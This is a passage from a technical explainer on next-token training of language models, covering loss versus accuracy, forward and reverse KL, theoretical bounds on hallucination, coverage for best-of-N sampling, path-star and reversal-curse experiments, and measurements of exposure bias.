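A model that is 80% accurate and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50 nats. One that is 85% accurate and 99% confident has a higher loss, 0.70 nats, because each of its mistakes has a loss of 4.6 nats. At that confidence, it would need to be 89% accurate to match the first model's loss.

To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings as short as those in training, lower loss went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. Overconfidence is a fault in a predictor, but raising the temperature can often reduce it without changing which answer the model ranks first. The loss therefore combines how often the model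 is right with how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and a user may want to know these separately.

The trade news site PYMNTS reported Pachocki's proposal to compare AI models by perplexity, along with DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove accuracy. The objection is correct, but a theorem about possible inputs and a test on bit strings can't show that perplexity ranks large models wrongly on ordinary text.

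### Covering everything or avoiding bad output

The loss also averages over human text only, and so does the KL divergence that training reduces, known as the forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, an average over what the model writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big]$$

Forward KL is large when the model assigns low probability to text that people write, while reverse KL is large when the model generates text that people would not write.

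Suppose half the stories in a newspaper are about students aged around 20, and half are about pensioners aged around 80. The ages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. A very limited model has to describe all the ages with one bell curve.

| Model's curve | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Share of its ages between 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 50, standard deviation 30.4 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 26% |
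| Narrow: mean 20, standard deviation 5 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.003% |

Forward KL is lower for the wide curve, even though a quarter of the people it generates are middle-aged, compared with hardly anyone in the newspaper, and 5% have a negative age. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, which produces only plausible ages but no pensioners. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) shows the same contrast and gives it as a possible reason why image models trained on forward KL produced poor pictures. For groups that do not overlap, *CoDMD* (2026) calculates that minimizing reverse KL selects the largest group, leaving a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of that group's share. Ignoring a minority of 10% would therefore give a reverse KL of only 0.105 nats.

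A language model could learn both groups, because it is not confined to one bell curve. The choice of divergence matters most when a model has too little capacity to fit everything, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) uses that case to illustrate it. But even for a large model, the loss penalizes neglecting a little human text far more than giving a little probability to nonsense, as the rare dialect example showed.

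Developers use forward KL partly because it needs only samples of human text. Reverse KL needs the probability that human writers would produce the model's output, which is known only if another model stands in for those writers. The broad coverage that forward KL encourages is also useful because it lets models produce new, valid sequences, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies reverse KL during generation to avoid unlikely, unreliable continuations.

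### Facts that appear only once

A model that covers everything has to give some probability to facts absent from its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to derive a minimum rate at which base models produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. They considered arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They also assumed error-free training text, to show that bad data is not the only cause of hallucinations.

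The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the statements in a sample express a fact that no other statement in the sample expresses, then about 20% of new statements will express facts missing from the sample. Now suppose that the model is calibrated, meaning that the facts it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. Roughly 20% of its output must then be statements that were not in the training data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, with a probability of at least 99%,

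$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $M$ is the share of the $n$ training statements whose fact appears only once, $|F|$ is the number of true facts and $|H|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. For birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones, the third term is 0.82 and the bound gives no information. It works for facts that can be wrong in many more ways, such as the details of a lunch. *Innovation* (2026) notes that another version of the bound, which makes weaker assumptions, becomes empty once the training set is large enough.

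Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached a more general result by comparing generation with classification. Their imagined test consists half of valid statements, drawn as they occur in text, and half of errors picked at random. The language model serves as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. With $|V|$ valid statements, the share of errors in the model's own output satisfies

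$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above the threshold $1/|E|$. If it rejects valid statements, those statements account for some share of real text, and a calibrated model must give the same share of its output to statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total output, so errors make up the rest of that share.

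The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It equals the rate at which the loss changes as one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If $\delta$ were not zero, scaling them in one direction would lower the loss, so training tends to make $\delta$ small.

For birthdays, which are arbitrary facts, this approach replaces the third term with $2/364$. If 20% of 100 million training examples concern a birthday that appears once, a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, country capitals recur throughout the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Errors can also have other causes, such as limited context. A model that sees only the last two words can't tell whether "out of" should lead to "his mind" or "her mind", however much data it has.

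The proof does not depend on predicting one token at a time. Any method that makes a model calibrated on text leads to the same errors, so eliminating exposure bias would not remove them.

The theorem's critics and the researchers who proved it agree that hallucination is avoidable in principle. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a poor predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. It attributes the falsehoods that survive post-training largely to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes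 guessing the better strategy.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) raises a different objection, proving that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations as rare as one likes. The two results are compatible if more data leaves fewer facts that appear only once. That is doubtful because more data keeps bringing in new rare items, which is also why it hardly reduced entropy drift in articles and stories. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

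In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases and made calibration worse, as the theory predicts. The size of the effect in a large model is harder to know because there is no agreed way to count the separate facts in a web-scale collection or to decide which are arbitrary.

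### Coverage and post-training

The habit of covering everything has a benefit later on. A simple way to improve answers is best-of-N sampling: draw $N$ answers and keep the one that scores highest on some test. It fails if the model gives good answers too little probability for any of them to turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this risk with the coverage profile,

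$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a whole answer. It is the share of answers in the data distribution to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability, so a low value is good. Forward KL is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, and a mean can conceal what happens in the tail.

Suppose one model gives every human answer a twentieth of its proper probability and puts the rest on nonsense, for a KL divergence of 3.0 nats. A second model is nearly perfect on 95% of answers but makes the other 5% about 500 million times too unlikely. Its divergence is 0.95 nats, so it has the lower loss. If the correct answers to a hard problem are all in that 5%, sampling from the second model will practically never produce one, while the first model needs only about 20 times as many draws as a perfect model.

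Chen and colleagues found a milder case in transformers trained on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted the chance of at least one correct answer in $N$ samples better than KL did. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. For reinforcement learning, they cite supporting evidence, including studies of repeated sampling, but say the minimal conditions are unknown.

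A low KL divergence implies some coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\log(N/e)$, but the bound is very weak for long answers. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to a divergence of 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, and the bound then guarantees a coverage failure of at most 10% only with at least $e^{101}$ draws.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem is more encouraging. Next-token training tends to produce good coverage even where the KL divergence is large, and for many families of models their bound has little or no dependence on length. This is because underrating a training answer by a factor of $N$ adds $\log N$ nats to the loss on that answer, so a model that does this to many answers cannot be the best fit. For example, a one-in-a-million event will probably be missing from 100,000 samples, and the best fit then gives it a probability of zero. That makes the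 KL divergence infinite, but the model fails to cover only one case in a million.

The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution, and it applies to the model that best fits the data, which ordinary training may not find. In a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues showed that plain gradient descent can bring back a dependence on length, and that limiting the size of each update removes it. They also propose choosing among saved models with a tournament, in which a model loses if a rival gives many held-out answers at least $N$ times more probability. But no choice of model helps if the training data contains no good answers.

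### What next-token prediction can learn

None of these results limits the tasks next-token training can teach. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even a linear predictor, which chooses each token by a weighted sum over the prefix, can learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data spells out the intermediate steps.

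Such a predictor can't decide in one step whether exactly one of two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1. With an extra token it can:

1. Write $a=1$ if $x_1+x_2\ge 2$, and $a=0$ otherwise.
2. Write the answer 1 if $x_1+x_2-2a\ge 1$, and 0 otherwise.

Each step only compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Any efficient program can be broken into a manageable number of such steps, and training data that shows every step turns one hard problem into many easy ones. Teacher forcing helps here because it supplies the correct earlier steps while the model learns each later one.

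The model must still carry out all the steps by itself afterwards. Malach's proof allows for this by requiring more accuracy per step as the number of steps $T$ grows. For a total failure rate of $\epsilon$, each step may fail at a rate of at most $\epsilon/T$. With enough data, a simple predictor can achieve that.

Malach tested the idea by training a network without attention on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems. It got 96.9% of answers exactly right on pairs of numbers it had not seen in training. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 61.8% of individual digits right but only 5.3% of whole answers, so here too an average over tokens overstates how often a model's answers are correct.

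The theorem refutes the claim that predicting the next token is too simple a task to produce complex reasoning, but it does not show that human text contains the necessary intermediate steps. The proof constructs its data from a program that already computes the function, and Malach accepts that such data may be hard or impossible to obtain. People usually publish the finished proof and leave out the scratch work. If the steps are missing, the model has to go straight to the answer in a single prediction, and for some functions no known method can efficiently learn to do that.

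## Controlled experiments: small tasks on which teacher forcing fails

In his argument about compounding errors, LeCun assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor and considers what happens when it runs on its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish this from the criticism that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning the right rule at all. Such a model gets the next token wrong even after a correct prefix, so its problem is not exposure bias. The evidence comes from small artificial tasks, because researchers know the right rule for these tasks and can check whether a model has learned it.

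### The path-star task

In a path-star graph, numbered points called nodes form several arms of equal length that lead away from one start node. The model reads a list of all the links in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must then write out the nodes on that arm, from start to goal.

Suppose one arm is 17→42→8→63, the other is 17→5→91→30, and the goal is 63. The model might read the links as 91→30, 17→42, 8→63, 5→91, 42→8, 17→5. The right answer is "17 42 8 63". The numbers and the order of the links differ in every example, so memorizing one graph doesn't help. The easy method is to start at the goal and work backwards, which never requires a choice because only 8 leads to 63, only 42 leads to 8, and only 17 leads to 42.

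Teacher forcing turns this answer into four separate predictions:

| Answer tokens already visible | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | Copy the start node |
| 17 | 42 | Trace the arm back from 63 |
| 17 42 | 8 | Find the link that begins with 42 |
| 17 42 8 | 63 | Find the link that begins with 8 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the last two rows a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup takes a single step, so the model learns it early. After that, the loss on 8 and 63 is almost zero, and these tokens hardly affect the parameters. The model then has to learn a procedure with several steps from the loss on 42 alone.

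This is hard because a nearly correct procedure lowers the loss no more than a completely wrong one. Suppose the task takes four steps and each step could be any of 10 simple operations. One wrong operation sends the trace to the wrong part of the graph, so only one of the 10,000 possible procedures lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search therefore grows exponentially with the length of the path. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that tracing an arm repeats the same operation at every step. A learner biased toward repeating operations would have only 10 procedures to try.

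A model that has learned only the lookup must pick an arm at random, so with $d$ arms it is right $1/d$ of the time. It can still score very well under teacher forcing. With two arms and a 20-token answer, it predicts 97.5% of tokens correctly at a mean loss of 0.035 nats, but gets half of its answers wrong.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a 12-layer transformer and a 12-layer Mamba (a recurrent design) from scratch, and also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and had already gone through pretraining. Each model trained on 200,000 examples of one graph shape and faced new graphs of the same shape in the test. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages of correct answers:

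| Arms | Nodes per path | Chance | Standard training | First node only | Teacherless | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, GPT-2 Large scored near chance on every graph. The two smaller models did no better, and on graphs with 20 arms they could not fit the training examples.

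Two checks support the proposed explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first node, all three followed that node's arm to its end at least 95% of the time on graphs with up to 10 arms, whether or not the arm led to the goal. When they gave the small transformer the correct first node, it stayed accurate even on paths of length 40, so compounding errors played almost no part in the failure.

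The models in the "first node only" column never had to predict the rest of the path, and they failed too. The easy tokens therefore don't interfere with learning the hard one, but under teacher forcing they no longer provide the information that would have made it learnable.

Teacherless training tests this directly. It keeps the same target tokens but replaces every answer token in the input with one dummy token, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph alone. Monea and colleagues had proposed the method in 2023 to speed up generation. Without visible answer tokens, the easiest node to predict is the one just before the goal, and the next easiest is the one before that. GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first, and on three of the five graphs in the table its accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect. The zeros mark graphs on which teacherless training was too difficult,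 and in most of these cases the model could not fit even the training examples. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba succeeded on none. Teacherless training is therefore more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it, because it shows that the same network can learn the right rule from the same examples.

Reversing the answer, so that the model writes from goal to start, makes every prediction a single lookup. This worked in almost every case, which shows that the networks could represent the solution. The failure doesn't contradict the chain rule of probability, since a model with the lowest possible loss would solve the task in either direction, but gradient descent doesn't find such a model when trained on the forward order.

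Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program wrapped around the trained model could extract a plan from it. That is too strong for this task, because a program could try each possible first node, let the model follow the arm from there, and check whether it ended at the goal. But the program would then be doing the planning, and trying every first node is feasible only when there are few of them.

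Another experiment used three-digit addition, where the first digit of the sum can depend on a carry from the last. Teacherless training learned the task from fewer examples than standard training did, and writing the digits in reverse made learning faster still. Teacher forcing slowed learning on this task but did not prevent it.

### How much depends on the format

The path-star failure depends on how the graph is presented. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure, but when each arm's links stayed in order and the question came before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded at every size from two to five arms. This success proves little, because the first node of an arm is then at a fixed distance from the goal in the list, and the model can find it by position.

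With the links fully shuffled, ordinary transformers with a causal mask still failed in every run. An encoder-decoder, which reads the graph without a causal mask and then writes the answer token by token, succeeded in up to 5 of 11 runs under teacher forcing, but only after Frydenlund added examples that paired the same graph with different goals. These examples made chance correlations less useful. A deeper model with no causal mask at all, trained to fill in hidden answer tokens, succeeded in nearly every run. The mask is part of the difficulty because it prevents the representation of a link from using links later in the list.

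Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got small causal transformers to learn the shuffled version. Standard training failed even on nine-node graphs with a constant supply of new examples, but several changes worked on small graphs:

- hiding some of the answer tokens in the input, or replacing them with random ones;
- training the model at each position to rank all the remaining nodes on the arm, as well as the next one;
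- training on trees with side branches and testing on path-star graphs;
- naming a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last one;
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths.

The last two changes leave the lookup shortcut fully available, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks easier versions of the same problem, since every example requires tracing the full path back from the target to the first node. If the target is only two steps from the start, the model has to trace back just one link to find the first node, and once it has learned that, it can learn to trace back two.

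This doesn't change the original result, since plain teacher forcing still fails on the original examples. But it weakens the inference from path-star graphs to stories or proofs, because ordinary text mixes easy and hard cases of most problems. However, all the remedies failed as the graphs got larger, and the random-target method worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions close to the original experiment.

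Frydenlund also tested having the model write out its reasoning before the answer. The task became trivial when the model first wrote the arm backwards. When it could instead list the arm's nodes in any order, it did not find the backward order and learned the task in only some runs. As in Malach's theorem, the training data had to show useful intermediate steps, not just leave room for them. A model might learn such steps through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, but these experiments did not test that.

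### A graph held in the weights

In these experiments, the model reads a new graph each time. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead used one fixed graph that the model had to memorize. The training data contained every link as a separate two-token example, in both directions, and the full paths for 75% of the arms. In the test, the model received only the end node of one of the remaining arms and had to write out the path to it.

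With standard next-token training, both a transformer and a Mamba model reached accuracies of up to 100% on unseen paths in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. A random guess on a graph with 10,000 arms is right once in 10,000 tries. The models could also learn to predict the first node when it was the only path token in the loss, whereas accuracy on that node stayed at chance when the model had to read the graph.

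The likely reason is that nodes on the same arm ended up with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model), even if they never appeared next to each other in training. To choose an arm, the model only needs to find the neighbour of the start node whose embedding best matches the goal's. This takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups, so the model avoids the exponential search. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, the models failed.

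This similarity appeared even in models trained only on single links, with no path-finding examples to encourage it. A plain table of links would have fitted that data just as well and is quicker to learn, so the paper's title describes the cause as unclear.

So the argument that the first node is intractable to learn depends on how the model stores the graph. Large models hold most of their knowledge in their weights, where related facts may already be close together. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues show this only for symbolic tasks, and they describe the evidence that models can reason through several steps in natural language without writing them out as mixed.

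### Tasks that need an unstated plan

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that have many right answers, unlike path-star questions, which have only one. The model has to produce new right answers. They compare these tasks to wordplay. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the punchline comes last, but the writer must have it in mind before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

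The simplest task uses a family tree in which 5 parents have 500 children each. The model sees examples of the form "child, child, parent" and must generate new valid examples. In another task, it must name three nodes of a memorized graph that are all linked to one another. In the remaining two, it must write a shuffled list of links that would form a ring or a line if put in order.

They score originality as the share of outputs that are valid, new and not repeated:

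$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of distinct valid outputs absent from the training data}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

If a model generates eight triplets, and three break the rules, two copy training examples and one repeats another output, its score is 2/8. Nagarajan and colleagues call this score "algorithmic creativity". It measures novelty within a fixed set of rules, which is much narrower than what people usually mean by creativity.

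Adding teacherless training to the standard objective raised the score of Google's Gemma 2B on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the family-tree and triangle tasks. Standard training did worse mainly because the model copied its training examples. Teacherless training helped little or not at all for models with around 90 million parameters. However, a diffusion model, which fills in all the tokens together over many rounds, scored up to five times higher than a next-token model of similar size.

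Their explanation again begins with a shortcut, which is that the parent is easy to predict once both children are visible. Predicting it therefore no longer trains the model to choose a parent first, and the model must instead learn which children can follow which. The family tree has only 2,500 parent–child links but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings, far more than the 50,000 training examples could cover. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every pair as a separate fact. A model that gives siblings similar embeddings could infer many of the pairs it never saw.

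A further test suggests that the shortcut explains only part of the gap between standard and teacherless training. When the parent came first in each example, standard training no longer needed any lookahead, and its score improved but stayed far below that of teacherless training on the original order. Teacherless training with the parent first scored highest. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data, so they present it as inefficiency, unlike the outright failure on path-star graphs. In a trial on news summaries, teacherless training made the output of larger GPT-2 models only slightly more varied at the same quality, and on one of the two data sets the difference was not always noticeable.

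### The reversal curse

Token order also affects which facts a model can recall. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each set contained 30 facts with 30 paraphrases of each. One set always put the name first and another always put the description first. A third gave each of its facts in both orders, to show the model that facts can be turned around. The largest GPT-3 model answered new questions about the first two sets as follows:

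| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the models were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random name from the data set. Using larger models, more facts or other training settings did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This test is less conclusive, since nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on, and post-training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, showed the same imbalance. The problem concerns what a model learns from its training text, because a model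 given "A is B" in its prompt can easily infer "B is A".

The chain rule suggests why. The probability that a name $A$ and a description $B$ occur together can be split in either order:

$$p(A,B)=p(A)\,p(B\mid A)=p(B)\,p(A\mid B)$$

If the name $A$ always comes before the description $B$, the loss trains only $p(A)$ and $p(B\mid A)$. The model can reach the lowest possible loss on those sentences without making the name likely after the description. This differs from the path-star task, where learning the right rule would have lowered the training loss. In principle, a program could recover the name from the forward probabilities by trying every known name and checking how well each one predicts the description, but ordinary generation does not do this.

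Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame the reversal curse on the next-token objective itself, because a model can learn a joint distribution in one order and fail to learn it in another. In their experiments, which included a more realistic task called WikiReversal, scaling up did not solve the problem, but objectives that do not favour one order reduced it considerably. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traces the same asymmetry to the weights of simplified models, where increasing the weight from $A$ to $B$ need not increase the weight from $B$ to $A$.

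More evidence points to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Kitouni and colleagues found that reversing tokens did not reliably fix the problem, so the way the text is reversed may matter. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also needed links in both directions for their large memorized graphs.

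The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the large number of facts that appear rarely.

### From toy tasks to large models

Nagarajan and colleagues say that success on a minimal task may not carry over to harder ones, but that "failure here guarantees failure in more complex tasks". Frydenlund's results contradict the second claim. By training on trees, which are more complicated than path-star graphs, models learned to solve path-star graphs that they could not learn directly, so simplifying a task can remove the examples that make it learnable.

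A failure on a toy task is therefore evidence only about problems with a similar structure. An early choice must depend on something that comes later, the later text must be easy to predict once the choice is visible, and the data must contain few easier cases to learn from. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels might fit this description. For example, a friend betrays the hero in chapter 2, and chapter 4 reveals that the friend was a double agent. A model could learn to write a revelation that explains an earlier betrayal without learning to plan the betrayal with the revelation in mind. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation. The largest model in their path-star experiments was GPT-2 Large, which is very small by current standards.

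A toy task can refute a general claim. The path-star task refutes the claim that teacher forcing will find any rule that the network can represent and the data supports. The memorized graphs refute the opposite claim, that next-token training can't teach a model to choose its first token by looking ahead. To study how often real text resembles either case, some researchers look for signs of planning in the internal activity of large models.

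## Measuring exposure bias in trained models

To measure exposure bias, researchers keep a trained model fixed and change its prefix. They have it continue human text, text it wrote itself, or text that they have deliberately corrupted, and compare the results. Let $Q_{\text{true}}(n)$ be the average quality of what the model writes after $n$ human tokens, and $Q_{\text{own}}(n)$ the average quality of what it writes after $n$ tokens of its own. The harm is the gap

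$$G(n)=Q_{\text{true}}(n)-Q_{\text{own}}(n)$$

Exposure bias predicts a positive gap, and compounding error predicts a gap that grows with $n$.

The hard part of measuring exposure bias is judging the quality of a model's continuations. Researchers can't use the loss for this, because a prefix that no human wrote has no true next token. They instead use human ratings, automatic scores, or tasks where a program can compute the right answer. Corrupting prefixes lets them control the number of errors, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes.

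### Hallucinated translations

Translations are easier to judge than stories because the source sentence fixes what the output should mean. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a transformer to translate German medical text into English, then tested it on medical text and four other kinds: computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1–2% for medical text and 33–35% for the other kinds. For example, the model translated a German instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which would suit a medicine leaflet.

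Unfamiliar input alone could cause this, regardless of the prefix. To check, Wang and Sennrich compared the correct English translation of each German sentence with a random English medical sentence of the same length. They fed each English sentence to the model as a prefix, token by token, and recorded the probability of every next token. On unfamiliar text, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities for both sentences were similar, so the German text did little to stop the model from continuing a wrong sentence once it had started one.

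The model had the same weakness on medical text, but the weakness did almost no harm there because the model strongly preferred the right opening tokens, so it rarely started badly. A test on familiar text alone could therefore miss most of the problem.

Further training on the model's own translations cut hallucinations from 33% to 26% for one version of the model and from 35% to 29% for another, leaving about four fifths of them. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias partly causes the hallucinations. But the extra training also scored whole sentences instead of single tokens, which could account for some of the improvement.

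### Accumulation or recovery

Two studies of open-ended text reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) compared how models continued human-written prefixes with how they continued their own. It scored the continuations for quality, diversity and consistency, and also collected human ratings. Continuations of the models' own prefixes were somewhat worse, but the gap was limited and did not grow with prefix length. The models could recover from a poor prefix, and the paper suggests that this offsets much of the harm.

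In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) treated generation as imitation learning. They found that errors do accumulate, that the accumulation leads to poor text, and that perplexity fails to capture it, as in the example of the two leaky models.

Both results could be right, because the gap at each token and the total over the whole text are different quantities. In the earlier example, which used invented rates, the model could recover from its slips and ended up off track about 9% of the time, however long the text. Someone comparing quality at different prefix lengths would see a small gap that soon stops growing. But over 1,000 tokens, about 90 would be off track, compared with the 10 we would expect from the model's error rate of 0.01 on true prefixes. Someone adding up errors would call that serious accumulation, even though the model can recover.

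### Repetition and the choice of decoding method

Whether a language model repeats a phrase over and over depends heavily on the decoding method, the rule for turning the model's probabilities into text, though researchers have often blamed exposure bias. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that searching for the most probable text tends to produce bland passages and loops, while sampling from all the tokens sometimes picks unlikely ones that make the text incoherent. It proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

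Even a perfect model can produce absurd text under the wrong decoding rule. Suppose a model correctly gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads on each flip. A program that always picks the most likely outcome will write "heads" forever, although 100 heads in a row would practically never happen. The decoding rule causes this error, since the model has no exposure bias.

Wang and Sennrich's translations show how much this matters in practice. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. That number is the beam size, and a size of 1 means always taking the most likely token. These are the hallucination rates on unfamiliar text for the better of their two baseline models:

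| Beam size | Standard training | After training on its own translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

A wider beam raised the hallucination rate from 27% to 39% with the same model. A hallucination starts with improbable tokens, so a narrow beam usually discards it early. A wide beam keeps it longer, and its later tokens, which are as probable as those of the correct translation, let it finish with the highest score. A study that compares human prefixes with a model's own therefore always measures the model together with a decoding method, and two groups can disagree only because they decoded differently.

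Repetition may also come from the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and repetition in its output. Preventing the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training greatly reduced repetition in the output. They argue that several earlier remedies, though based on different theories, worked because they penalized repetition in the training data. A literature summary in *DharmaOCR* (2026) concludes that repetition has no single root cause and isn't solely a decoding failure. Because repetition can have other causes, it is weak evidence of exposure bias.

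### Models that see their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of judging quality by using a task with computable answers. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the plan and the necessary knowledge, so a wrong total could only come from a mistake in carrying out the steps.

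All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Each turn was scored only on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so the drop was not merely old errors carrying over. If the total should have been 40 but the model had written 38, adding 5 to get 43 counted as correct.

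Models generally do worse on longer inputs, so Sinha and colleagues had to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

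Larger models handled long histories better. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100. But scale did not eliminate self-conditioning, and accuracy still fell steadily as the history contained more errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model conditions on its own mistakes and learns from examples in a prompt for the same reason, namely that it produces the most likely continuation. If so, this differs from what happens after a strange prefix such as "I took a took". People who have made several arithmetic mistakes often make another, so a column of wrong sums is not strange, and a perfect predictor of human text would assign a higher probability to errors after it. The effect is still a harm of training only on human text, but there is no reason to expect a lower loss to remove it.

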